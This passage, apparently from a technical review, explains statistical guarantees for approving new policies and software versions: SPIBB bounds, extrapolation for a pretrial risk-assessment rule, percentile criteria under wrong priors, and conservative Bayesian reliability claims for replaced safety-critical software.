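2. In each state, give every marked action exactly the probability that the current version gives it.
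3. Move all the remaining probability to whichever unmarked action looks best in the estimated model.
4. Recalculate the value of each action under the new policy, and repeat step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the robot at a junction crosses slowly with probability 0.6, crosses fast with probability 0.35 and turns back with probability 0.05, and the log has 60, 35 and 5 examples of these actions. With a threshold of ten examples, turning back keeps its probability of 0.05, however good or bad its five examples look. If crossing fast has a higher estimated value than crossing slowly, it gets the remaining 0.95.

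The theorem promises that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true performance is no more than ζ below the current version's. In the form that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, give,

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N_min) × ln(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ) − [ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_old, M̂)].

V is the largest absolute value a return can have, and M̂ is the estimated model. The first term allows for errors in that model. It shrinks as the threshold rises, and it grows with 1 / (1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter. The bracket is the improvement the estimated model predicts. If this is larger than the allowance for error, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

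An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues depended on the number of examples of the rarest state-action pair in the log, which is often zero. In SPIBB the developer chooses N_min, so a few unseen pairs no longer make the bound useless. But the theorem needs a very large N_min to give a useful guarantee. Laroche and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 and included a 5 × 5 grid with four actions among their test environments. With δ at 5%, the first term is then 80V × √(51.2 / N_min). To reduce it to a tenth of V, the developer would need about 33 million examples of an action in a state before changing its probability.

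In practice, developers use far smaller thresholds. Nadjahi and colleagues, who introduced a variant called Soft-SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), used a threshold of 10 for SPIBB because it seemed the best compromise. In the grid, that threshold would make the first term 181V, although no policy can do more than 2V worse than another. At ten examples, the margin in Petrik and colleagues' formula is still above 2, so SPIBB would treat an action as well understood when the uncertainty set still allowed it to have any effect at all.

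Part of the excess comes from allowing every action to lead to any of the 25 cells. If the developer knew in advance which five cells each move could reach, the 2²⁵ in the formula would become 2⁵, and the requirement would fall to about 15 million examples. Most of the remaining excess comes from the long horizon, which multiplies the requirement by 400.

The case for SPIBB at practical thresholds is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues generated a random dataset, trained a policy with each method and measured its true performance, repeating this 100,000 times in various small environments. SPIBB did better than existing methods on both average performance and safety, measured as the mean of the worst 1% of runs. In a later benchmark by Nadjahi and colleagues, SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB were also the most reliable, though an older method that penalises rarely tried actions matched their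 average performance.

Laroche and colleagues also tried a version that can lower the probability of a rarely seen action but never raise it. This version has no safety theorem, because it can drop a good action after a few unlucky results, but it was even safer in their experiments. They suggest it may do worse over a series of updates, where it can help to keep trying rare actions to collect more data on them.

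The later variants are more flexible but have looser bounds. Soft-SPIBB replaces the threshold with a limit on the total change in each state, and changes to poorly understood actions count for more towards that limit. Simão and colleagues dealt with logs of human decisions, where the current policy's probabilities are unknown, by estimating them from the log. This increases both ζ and the error level. In the same grid, with 1,000 trajectories and the error level raised by two percentage points, ζ rises by about 0.8 times the largest possible return.

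Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian and start from a criterion that uses a posterior. But the theorem's guarantee is frequentist, because its formula comes from a counting inequality that uses no prior, the same kind that Petrik and colleagues use for their margins.

### Risk scores for people awaiting trial

SPIBB can change the probability of an action only if the log contains examples of it. Many public rules are deterministic, so the log contains no outcomes of a different decision in the same circumstances. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with the Public Safety Assessment, which judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, see when they decide whether to release someone before trial.

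The assessment includes a flag for the risk of new violent crime. Arrestees get points for a violent current charge, a pending charge and past convictions, and anyone with four or more points gets the flag. A flag automatically leads to a recommendation of cash bail with the strictest supervision, although the judge can decide otherwise.

The data came from a randomised trial with a single judge and 1,891 first-arrest cases. In 948 of them, chosen at random, the judge received the assessment. The assessment always followed the same rule, so the judge never received an unflagged assessment for someone with five points, and importance sampling would have to divide by that assessment's probability, which is zero.

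Fitting a curve to the observed cases and extending it to the others is risky. In a simulation from their supplemental appendix, Ben-Michael and colleagues fitted flexible curves on each side of a threshold and chose the policy that looked best. That policy did much worse than the existing rule because the curves were far off where there were no data.

They instead put bounds on the missing cases. For each number of points, they estimated how much giving the judge an assessment changed the chance that the arrestee would commit no violent crime. The trial measured this effect for unflagged assessments at zero to three points and for flagged ones at four to six. To bound the rest, they assumed that the effect changes by at most λ with each additional point.

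λ was the largest jump between neighbouring estimates (0.016 for unflagged assessments and 0.433 for flagged ones) multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, the unflagged effect can change by at most 0.048 per point, so its value at five points must be within 0.096 of its value at three, with a further allowance for sampling error. The flagged effect can change by up to 1.3 per point, which rules out almost nothing for a quantity between −1 and 1. The data could therefore support flagging fewer people, but not more.

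The best threshold also depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag. Ben-Michael and colleagues left that judgment to policymakers and affected communities, and calculated results for a range of values. If a violent crime is up to seven times as bad as a flag, the worst-case method raises the threshold from four points to at least six, even with a safety factor of 10. A threshold of six would flag 95% fewer people. At higher ratios, the result depends more on the safety factor, and the method often keeps the existing threshold.

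The change is so large because the assessment made no meaningful difference to violent crime except among people with six points. Yet at five points, it raised the share of cash bail decisions by over 30 percentage points.

Other results in the appendix are less favourable to changing the rule. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for new weights for the risk factors, at first assuming that the factors' effects add together. When they allowed pairs of factors to interact, there was too much uncertainty to change the rule safely unless they counted a violent crime as no more harmful than a flag. A test of the simpler assumption gave some evidence against it for flagged cases (p = 0.067), but none for unflagged ones (p = 0.75). When they counted the harm of the judge requiring cash bail, instead of the harm of a flag, they found no new weights that were safe after allowing for sampling error.

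### When the set is wrong

A set of environments built from data can miss the true one, so the guarantee is again frequentist. In the threshold analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues used 80% confidence bands, so the error level was already 20%. Their theorem adds a second error level and a margin for sampling error. If the second error level is 5% and a violent crime counts as seven times as bad as a flag, the theorem gives 75% confidence but still allows the new rule's average value per case to be more than 4 below the old one's, on a scale where a flag counts as a loss of 1. Flagging everybody would lose less than that. As with SPIBB, the formal bound is too loose to support the decision by itself.

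The 20% also covers only the effects that the trial measured, not the chance that λ is too small. No amount of data from the existing rule would reveal that mistake. If unflagged people with five points are much more dangerous than those with three, the true effect lies outside the set and the safety theorem doesn't apply. The safety factor makes this less likely, but nobody can say how likely it is without further assumptions.

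If the set of environments is too small, a bad candidate can pass just as a good one does. In the extreme case, the set contains only the estimated model, which is then trusted completely. If the log contains 20 fast crossings without an accident, the estimated chance of tipping over is zero, although a true chance of 13% would produce such a record about 6% of the time. Simão and colleagues describe policies trained this way that perform terribly in the real environment.

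When the set is too large, the method keeps the current version. Two of the methods that Laroche and colleagues compared with SPIBB did this because their safety tests rejected every candidate. A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that it also widens the possible gap between the chosen policy and the best one. In their setting, that gap may never close, because the existing rule never produces the missing cases.

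A set can also be wrong because it ignores how transitions are related. The sets that Petrik and colleagues use let each transition take its worst value independently of the others. Suppose the current route has five junctions, the candidate's route has four different ones, and the robot slips at each junction with a probability between 1% and 3%. If the floor is the same everywhere, the candidate's route is always safer. But the set includes an environment where the probability is 3% at each junction on the candidate's route and 1% at each junction on the current one. The candidate then has 0.12 expected slips against 0.05, so the reviewer rejects it. Comparing both policies in the same environment doesn't help, because the routes share no junctions.

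Knowledge of the environment can give the set a better shape. In the battery experiment, Petrik and colleagues treated the physics of charging as known and only the movement of prices as uncertain, so they only had to estimate transitions between ten price levels, rather than transitions for 1,000 state-action pairs. The robot's developer could similarly assume that the slip probability is the same at every junction. The candidate would then pass, but if a junction on its route were icy, the approval could be a mistake that the error level does not cover.

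## Posterior guarantees for a new policy, and what a wrong prior does to them

A reviewer can also put knowledge of the environment into a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability. Far-fetched environments then no longer count as much as likely ones, so more candidates pass. The resulting posterior guarantee is only as reliable as the prior.

### The percentile criterion

A prior and a log together give a posterior over environments. Each environment M implies a performance ρ(π, M) for a policy π, so the posterior also shows how probable each level of performance is. The *percentile criterion* is to choose the policy π and the threshold y that solve

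max over π and y of y, subject to Pr(ρ(π, M) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

When δ is 5%, y is a policy's fifth-percentile performance, and the criterion selects the policy with the highest y. If y is at or above the performance floor, the posterior probability that the policy falls below the floor is at most 5%. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2021) that setting δ to zero gives the worst case and setting it to 50% gives the median.

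The percentile is taken over environments rather than runs, so a policy whose average return is good in 95% of the plausible environments can still have many bad runs in each of them.

In practice, developers often use a small set of learned models in place of a full posterior, and score a policy by its k-th worst result across them. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) describes two drawbacks. The score ignores every model except the k-th worst, and with ten models the developer can set δ only in steps of 10%. With k = 1, the score is the worst case over the models.

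Optimising the percentile criterion exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually build a set that contains the true environment with posterior probability 1 − δ, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set. The resulting threshold is valid but often well below the best possible y.

### Uncertainty sets from posterior samples

Petrik and Russel build the set separately for each action in each state:

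1. Choose a prior for the transition probabilities and update it with the log.
2. Draw many possible transition distributions from the posterior (1,000 in their experiments).
3. Average the draws to get the centre of the set.
4. Measure each draw's distance from the centre by adding up the absolute differences.
5. Choose the smallest margin that leaves less than δ / (|S| |A|) of the draws outside.

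Dividing δ among the state-action pairs, as the frequentist formula also does, requires many posterior draws. A 25-cell grid with four actions has 100 pairs, so a δ of 5% allows each pair one draw in 2,000 outside its margin, and 1,000 draws would be too few to locate that margin.

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed a junction fast 50 times and tipped over on two of those crossings. For one action with two outcomes, the frequentist counting formula from the last section gives an upper limit of 25% on the chance of tipping. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary crossing where the robot tips and one where it doesn't, so the posterior mean is 3/52, or 5.8%. The 95% margin around that mean is 6.1 percentage points, which gives an upper limit of 11.8%.

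Hardly any of this improvement comes from the prior, since the exact frequentist bound for two accidents in 50 crossings is 12.1%. The counting formula gives a wide set because it must hold for every possible distribution and adds up the chances of error over every group of outcomes. Exact frequentist sets are hard to compute when there are many outcomes, but sampling from a posterior is still easy. An informative prior can narrow the set further, for example by linking similar states so that data from one also count towards the others.

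*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) compared the returns that each kind of set could guarantee with 95% confidence, using 100 logged examples of each action in each state. The tasks were swimming along a river, controlling a pest, ordering stock and balancing a pole on a cart.

| Task | Frequentist | Bayesian | Frequentist, reshaped | Bayesian, reshaped |
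|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 490 | 2,278 | 7,156 | 21,591 |
| Pest control | −110,656 | −107,348 | −42,236 | −7,552 |
| Stock | 184 | 295 | 242 | 419 |
| Pole | 22.9 | 23.9 | 26.0 | 26.4 |

The reshaped sets allow larger errors in some transition probabilities than in others. For each kind of set, the table gives the better result from two distance measures. On three of the four tasks, a reshaped frequentist set gave a higher guarantee than an ordinary Bayesian one. On the pole task, changing the distance measure alone, from the sum of the differences to the largest single difference, raised the ordinary frequentist guarantee from 3.5 to 22.9.

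Some of the Bayesian advantage on the river task probably comes from the prior, which ruled out impossible moves. Petrik and Russel tried the reverse, with a prior that was uniform over all states and frequentist sets that excluded any move missing from the log. The ordinary Bayesian sets were then only slightly better.

### Why a 95% region is too large

Reshaping works because only some errors affect the policy's value. Shifting probability between two equally good outcomes has no effect. But if one outcome is far worse than the rest, even a small error in its probability matters a lot. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the loss from using a set depends on its *span*, the difference between the highest and lowest expected value of the next step across the set's members. Across five tasks, reshaping the sets to reduce their span cut the shortfall in guaranteed return by an average factor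 of 2.8 for Bayesian sets and 1.6 for frequentist ones. The frequentist proof requires the developer to choose the shape using separate data.

Even a well-shaped region is larger than the percentile criterion needs. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three outcomes, two worth 0.25 and one worth −1. The posterior is equivalent to having seen them 10, 10 and 1 times, and δ is 20%. The smallest region of the usual shape that holds 80% of the posterior includes a distribution in which the bad outcome has probability 0.18, so it guarantees a return of only

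0.25 × 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.025.

The criterion itself depends only on x, the probability of the bad outcome. Under this posterior, the chance that x exceeds any given value is (1 − x)²⁰, which is 20% at x = 0.077. At that value, the return is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077 = 0.153 (Lobo and colleagues give 0.17). The region protects against x = 0.18, and x has only a 2% chance of exceeding that, so a reviewer who asked for 80% confidence gets 98%. If the floor were 0.1, a reviewer using the region would refuse a policy with a 92% posterior chance of being safe.

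Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, a credible region extends too far in at least one direction, by a factor that grows like the square root of the number of possible next states. At the 95% level, their formula gives a factor of at least 3.7 for 25 next states and at least 6.7 for 100.

For each action in each state, their algorithm computes the value under every posterior draw and takes the δ/|S| percentile, repeating this until the values settle, so it doesn't need to build a set. On a stock-ordering task with δ at 5%, the resulting policy had a fifth-percentile return of 458, compared with 370 for ordinary credible regions, 454 for reshaped ones and zero for frequentist sets. On a pest-control task, the figures were −4,577, −6,013, −5,408 and −9,127, in the same order. All the Bayesian methods did about equally well on the river task.

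Petrik and Russel had already proposed a partial remedy in 2019. Their algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess of each state's value and builds a set of possible environments just large enough for that guess. It then solves the problem using that set and adds the resulting values to its list of guesses, repeating until the set is large enough for the latest values. The set need not contain the true environment with 95% probability. This method is not valid for a frequentist guarantee, because the computed values depend on the data, which a frequentist treats as random.

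They tested the methods on a single decision with five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets of each size. Estimates from credible regions and from frequentist sets were never too high, although a 5% error rate would have been acceptable. RSVF's estimates were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete tasks, even RSVF made no errors, so it was too cautious.

None of this evidence shows what happens when the prior is wrong. In the single-decision test, Petrik and Russel drew the true environment from the prior. Lobo and colleagues scored their policies on environments drawn from the same posterior they used for training.

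### A developer with the wrong prior

Suppose the safety limit is again a failure rate of 0.003, good updates fail at a rate of 0.001, and bad ones fail at 0.004. A developer believes that 10% of updates are bad and approves an update when the posterior chance that it is bad is at most 5%. After n trials without a failure, the odds that the update is bad are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.996 / 0.999)ⁿ,

and they have to fall to 5/95. That takes 249 clean trials.

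A bad update passes this test with probability 0.996²⁴⁹, or 37%, and a good one with probability 78%. If the developer is right that 10% of updates are bad, then out of 1,000 updates, 37 bad ones and 702 good ones pass, so 5% of the approved updates are bad. The posterior guarantee holds even though more than a third of bad updates pass, because few updates are bad. A developer who believed that only 4% of updates were bad could approve every update without testing.

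Now suppose that half of all updates are bad. Out of 1,000, the test passes 184 bad ones and 390 good ones, so 32% of the approved updates are bad. The developer still calculates a 5% chance that each approved update is bad. No single test record would reveal the mistake, but the failure rate might, because it would be 43% instead of the 26% expected if 10% of updates were bad. A developer who tracked failures could notice the difference after a few dozen updates.

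A frequentist who wants to pass at most 5% of bad updates needs 748 clean trials. (The frequentist in the first section needed 998 because a bad update there could have any failure rate above 0.003.) A good update passes 748 trials only 47% of the time. The share of approved updates that are bad depends on how many bad ones developers submit:

| Bad updates among those submitted | Bad among approved, 249 trials | Bad among approved, 748 trials |
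|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 32% | 10% |
| 90% | 81% | 49% |

The frequentist guarantee holds in every row, since only 5% of bad updates pass. But when 90% of updates are bad, 45 bad ones and 47 good ones pass out of every 1,000, so about half of the approvals are mistakes. A Bayesian with the correct prior would require 1,710 clean trials to bring that share down to 5%, and only 18% of good updates would pass that test.

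As the first section's example showed, the two guarantees limit different quantities. If b is the share of submitted updates that are bad, then

share of approved updates that are bad = b × Pr(approve | bad) / Pr(approve).

A frequentist guarantee limits Pr(approve | bad) for any value of b, while a posterior guarantee limits the whole expression, but only if the prior's value of b is correct.

Online experiments show the same gap. Companies commonly test product changes on a random share of their users and treat a result as significant at the 5% level. At the median organisation, only about 10% of the tested changes succeed. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) calculated in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* that, at this success rate, 22% of the significant results are false positives.

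The frequentist error rate suits a regulator setting a test for many developers, because it measures how often a bad update would pass and stays valid even if developers respond to an easy test by submitting worse updates. A hospital about to install an approved update wants to know the posterior probability that this particular update is bad. Calculating that requires a reasonable estimate of b, or at least a range of priors.

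### How much damage a wrong prior does

Small errors in the prior do little harm here. If 11% of updates are bad instead of 10%, the share of bad updates among those approved rises from 5% to 5.5%. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh et al., 2021) proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, an algorithm that chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. Over H decisions, a wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most about H²ε, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the wrong and correct priors give to any event.

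The bound weakens quickly as the number of decisions grows. With 100 decisions, each worth at most 1, an ε of 1% allows a loss of about 100 (ignoring constants and logarithms), which is the maximum possible total reward. The result also concerns average reward, and a policy can lose little on average while breaking a safety limit more often.

An overly pessimistic prior leads to unnecessary testing. A developer who wrongly believed that 90% of updates were bad would require 1,710 clean trials instead of 249. In the related problem of choosing drug doses, *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) shows how to calculate the minimum loss from a confidently wrong prior before treating anyone. For example, patients who lack the enzyme DPD react very differently to the chemotherapy drug 5-FU, so a prior based on the general population is badly wrong for them, and the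 training data may not reveal a small change in the mix of patients.

### When the two approaches agree

In some cases, the prior makes almost no difference. Suppose a Bayesian reviewer gives every failure rate between 0 and 1 equal prior weight and wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 0.003. After n clean trials, the posterior chance of a higher rate is 0.997ⁿ⁺¹, so the reviewer approves after 997 clean trials, one fewer than the frequentist in the first section needs. This uniform prior gives a 99.7% chance that the update is unsafe before testing begins, so it is less neutral than it sounds. A prior with more weight on low failure rates would lead to much earlier approval.

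The prior's influence fades as data accumulate. Under the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, which Lobo and colleagues use in their analysis, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the same spread as the frequentist estimate, so 95% credible regions become approximately 95% confidence regions. The theorem requires a correct model, a prior that doesn't exclude the truth, and plenty of data on every unknown quantity. A control method in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (2025) relies on similar conditions. It uses a credible interval as its uncertainty set and shrinks the interval as the posterior concentrates around the true value.

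An approval rule can prevent the data from outweighing the prior. The developer in the example stops after 249 clean trials because the prior makes that enough for approval, and so never collects the data that would outweigh it. The prior also continues to influence the posterior for any action that the current version rarely takes.

### Checking a Bayesian rule by simulation

A developer can measure a Bayesian rule's error rates while still using the prior. One check is to draw a true failure rate from the prior, simulate test data, apply the rule, and repeat many times. About 5% or fewer of the approved updates should be bad. This can catch programming errors, but it can't show that the prior is wrong, because the simulation uses the same prior.

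To estimate the frequentist error rate, the developer instead fixes one unsafe failure rate, simulates many datasets from it and calculates the fraction that lead to approval, then repeats this for other unsafe rates. The highest fraction is the one that matters. Some regulators ask for such simulations.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports both types of check for 95% intervals that combine human labels with automatic ones. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, each with a different true value, about 5% of the intervals missed that value. This average could have hidden a few true values for which the method nearly always failed, so the researchers took 20 of the values that the intervals had missed and simulated 1,000 new datasets for each. The intervals missed each value between 37 and 54 times out of 1,000 (4.49% overall), so the original misses were mostly due to chance.

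Bayesian intervals also do well in simulations of small language-model evaluations. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with few questions, only Bayesian intervals and the frequentist Wilson interval had close to the intended coverage. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated pass-or-fail evaluations with 15 to 100 questions and found average coverage of 95.6% for a Bayesian interval with a standard prior, 95.3% for Wilson and 82.5% for the bootstrap. In the worst setting for each method, coverage fell to 89.0% for the Bayesian interval and 90.8% for Wilson.

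The pass rate for the rule with 249 clean trials can be calculated without simulation as (1 − p)²⁴⁹, where p is the failure rate. It is 37% at a failure rate of 0.004 and rises to 47% just above the limit, at rates that the developer's two-point prior ruled out. To keep the pass rate at or below 5% for every unsafe update, the developer would have to require 998 clean trials, as many as the frequentist requires.

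## Replacing software with a version thought to be better

A nuclear reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down when a sensor detects dangerous conditions. An engineer who replaces the system's software may not be able to run enough tests to show that the new version is reliable. But the engineer has the old version's record, and usually good reasons to think the new version is at least as good. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much confidence in the new version this evidence justifies. Regulators of medical devices and railways already accept informal arguments of this kind.

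An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a prior probability for every possible pair of failure rates for the two versions. Few assessors could justify these probabilities, and the last section showed how much damage a wrong prior can do.

### A few beliefs instead of a full prior

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only beliefs that assessors can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that this system fails on at most one demand in 10,000". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. The method updates all of them on the test results and takes the worst answer. The prior that gives this answer is called the *least favourable prior*. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for a single system.

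It combines the posterior guarantee with the worst-case guarantee. In the first section's notation, the rule is

approve only if Pr(r(θ) > L | D) ≤ δ under every prior in U,

where U is now a set of priors. The first section did this on a small scale, with a prior weight that could lie anywhere between 20% and 80%. The guarantee holds if the correct prior is anywhere in the set. The assessor's few stated beliefs therefore have to be right, but nothing depends on the details they left out.

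Littlewood and colleagues put a bound on a slightly different quantity, the new version's *expected* failure probability. This is the probability, given everything the assessor knows, that it will fail on the next demand.

### Two beliefs and a clean record

The assessor states two beliefs:

- With confidence c, the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old version's.
- With confidence 1 − α, the old version's failure probability is at most q.

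In the main example, c is 0.9, α is 0.01 and q is 0.001. The first belief has a 10% chance of being wrong and the second a 1% chance. In the worst case these chances don't overlap, so both beliefs hold with probability 0.89, and the new version then fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The assessor has said nothing about the other 11%, so the worst case is that the new version always fails:

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

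The general formula is 1 − (c − α)(1 − q), or simply 1 if c is no larger than α.

Nobody seriously believes that a finished protection system has an 11% chance of failing every time, and a single successful test rules it out. After n tests without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the 11% on some lower failure probability z, and the expected failure probability is

[0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.89 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ].

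The worst value of z is intermediate, because a system with a high z would probably have failed a test already, and one with a low z does little harm.

| Failure-free tests | Least favourable z | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.0956 | 0.00513 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.001 |

Ten tests reduce the figure by a factor of more than 20. After 1,000 tests, it is almost equal to the bound on the old version.

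### The floor

The figure never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new version passes and even if both beliefs are held with complete certainty. The belief that the old version fails at most once in 1,000 demands allows it to fail exactly that often, and a new version that is "no worse" may be exactly as good. The least favourable prior therefore puts all its probability at 0.001 or above, and no test result can move it lower.

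After 10,000 tests without a failure, a frequentist analysis that ignores the old version would give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability of failure. This bound and the conservative method's figure measure different things, but by this stage the conservative method is clearly wasting test evidence.

The problem is even worse under the posterior guarantee, because the reviewer may never approve the new version. Suppose the safety limit is 0.001 and δ is 5%. The least favourable prior can put the 11% probability that the new version is unsafe just above the limit, and the other 89% exactly on it. Testing can't distinguish these two cases, so the posterior probability that the new version is unsafe stays at 11%, which is above δ.

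Whether the floor matters depends on the target. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the targets for the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England as 0.001 for the main, software-based protection system and 0.0001 for its hardwired backup. The assessor in the example can't quite reach the first target, but would get to 0.00054 after 1,000 clean tests if they had 99% confidence that the old version's failure probability was at most 0.0005.

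The floor disappears if the assessor assigns some probability to the old version having no faults. Suppose that probability is 50%. Since the assessor is 90% confident that the new version is no worse, there is at least a 40% chance that both are faultless. A faultless version passes every test, so each clean test makes this possibility more likely. The worst-case figure falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000.

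A belief in faultlessness may be reasonable for a protection system simple enough to verify thoroughly, though Littlewood and colleagues say that how best to estimate the probability of faultlessness is still an open question. The belief is much harder to defend for machine learning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, rule out faultlessness for self-driving cars, whose software relies on imperfect learned components.

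An assessor who knows the old version well can instead state a full probability distribution for its failure rate. If c is 0.9, the floor is the tenth percentile of that distribution. For one distribution with an average of 0.001, Littlewood and colleagues put the floor at about 0.0001, but the worst-case figure was still 0.000135 after 100,000 clean tests.

### Why the old version's distribution is a bad prior

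Suppose an assessor has a full distribution for the old version and is certain that the new version is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old version's distribution as the new version's prior and updating it in the ordinary way gives a result that is too optimistic, although this approach seems cautious.

In one example, c is 1 and the old version's failure probability has a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, whose mean is about 0.001. After n clean tests, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 / (900.9 + n).

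| Failure-free tests | Shortcut | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.00047 | 0.00050 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 |

The two agree before testing, but the worst case is 67% higher after 10,000 tests and about three times as high after 100,000.

A simpler example shows why. Suppose the old version's failure probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. If the new version is identical to the old one, 1,000 clean tests almost prove that its failure probability is 0.0001, because a version with a failure probability of 0.01 would pass them all only about once in 23,000 attempts. The expected failure probability is then 0.0001.

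Suppose that the developer has improved the bad kind, so that it fails with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01. The new version is never worse than the old one and may be much better, but its remaining faults are harder to detect. The improved bad kind passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so a clean record is much weaker evidence that the software is good, and the expected failure probability after the tests is 0.00036. The least favourable prior works in the same way. It makes the new version as good as the old one where the old one is good, and better where the old one is bad, but only by enough to pass the tests.

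### Where the confidence comes from

Everything so far assumes that the assessor can put a number on c. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had done so, although people often make the argument informally. They suggest that c = 0.5 would be a cautious choice for a bug fix, because programmers who fix a bug succeed more often than they make things worse. They also suggest that c can be close to 1 if developers add an independent safety monitor, because the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. It is not exactly 1 because the addition may introduce a design fault.

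Confidence based on similarity can be badly misplaced. The Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding, and its first flight failed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a more modest case, a diagnostic tool that differs only in its interface from one that hospitals have used safely for two years, and warns that such analogies weaken as systems diverge. The analogy is weaker for a retrained model, which can share its predecessor's architecture and still behave differently on many inputs. A record of how often earlier retraining made things worse would be better evidence.

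In the main example, though, the exact value of c hardly matters once there are test results. After 1,000 clean tests, the worst-case figure is 0.00129 if c is 0.5, 0.00104 if c is 0.9 and 0.00101 if c is 0.99. But c matters a lot when the assessor relies on faultlessness to remove the floor. If the old version has a 50% chance of being faultless and c is also 0.5, the guaranteed chance that both versions are faultless is zero, and the floor returns.

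*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses sets of priors for language models and acknowledges that it is still hard to get experts to state their beliefs. It recommends using the method to explore how the conclusion changes with the assumptions, which is probably the safest use of an uncertain c.

### Confidence in improvement

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extended the method to calculate the posterior probability that the new version meets its limit, which the posterior guarantee requires. They also let the "new version" be the same system in a new environment, and called the general belief *confidence in improvement*. The assessor also states some confidence in an engineering goal much stricter than the limit, to avoid an 11% doubt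 that never shrinks.

In one example, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to deploy it in another. The limit is one fatal accident per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, and the goal is one per 10 billion. The company is 90% confident that the car meets the goal in each city and wants 95% confidence that it meets the limit in the second. If the company ignores the test results from the first city, it must drive the car 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal accident.

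Suppose the company is also 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first. By the formula of Salako and colleagues, 460 million fatality-free miles in the first city reduce the requirement in the second to about 17 million. But 10 billion such miles in the first city raise the requirement to about 112 million, more than the company would need if it ignored the first city.

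This reversal happens because the least favourable prior assigns the 5% doubt to a car that is almost perfect in the first city and just misses the limit in the second. Each clean mile in the first city makes that combination more likely. Salako and colleagues agree that experience would not support such a belief, but none of the company's stated beliefs excludes it. They advise assessors who get an absurd least favourable prior to look for omitted evidence or a mistake in their stated beliefs. They also warn that a strange prior can be the extreme case of plausible ones, so assessors can't dismiss it just because they dislike the result. A stricter belief, that the chance of improvement is the same over several ranges of the old failure rate, postponed the reversal but did not prevent it.

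*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports similarly limited gains. For a self-driving car that had already completed 200 failure-free test scenarios in a new setting, adding 1,000 from the old setting raised confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, where it levelled off. The 1,000 old scenarios had about the same effect as 120 new ones.

### Tests that pass together

All these calculations treat the tests as independent. In their two papers on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns, the failure probability x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. The tests are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a system with x = 0.001 passes a million tests with probability 0.999. In practice, this could happen if every test is too easy or if the program that checks the results misses failures.

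Suppose the assessor gives a small probability to test results being positively correlated, and none to the system being faultless. As the system passes more tests, the worst-case confidence that it meets its limit first rises, then falls towards zero. This is because any system with independent failures would eventually fail a test, so a long enough run of passes suggests that something is wrong with the tests.

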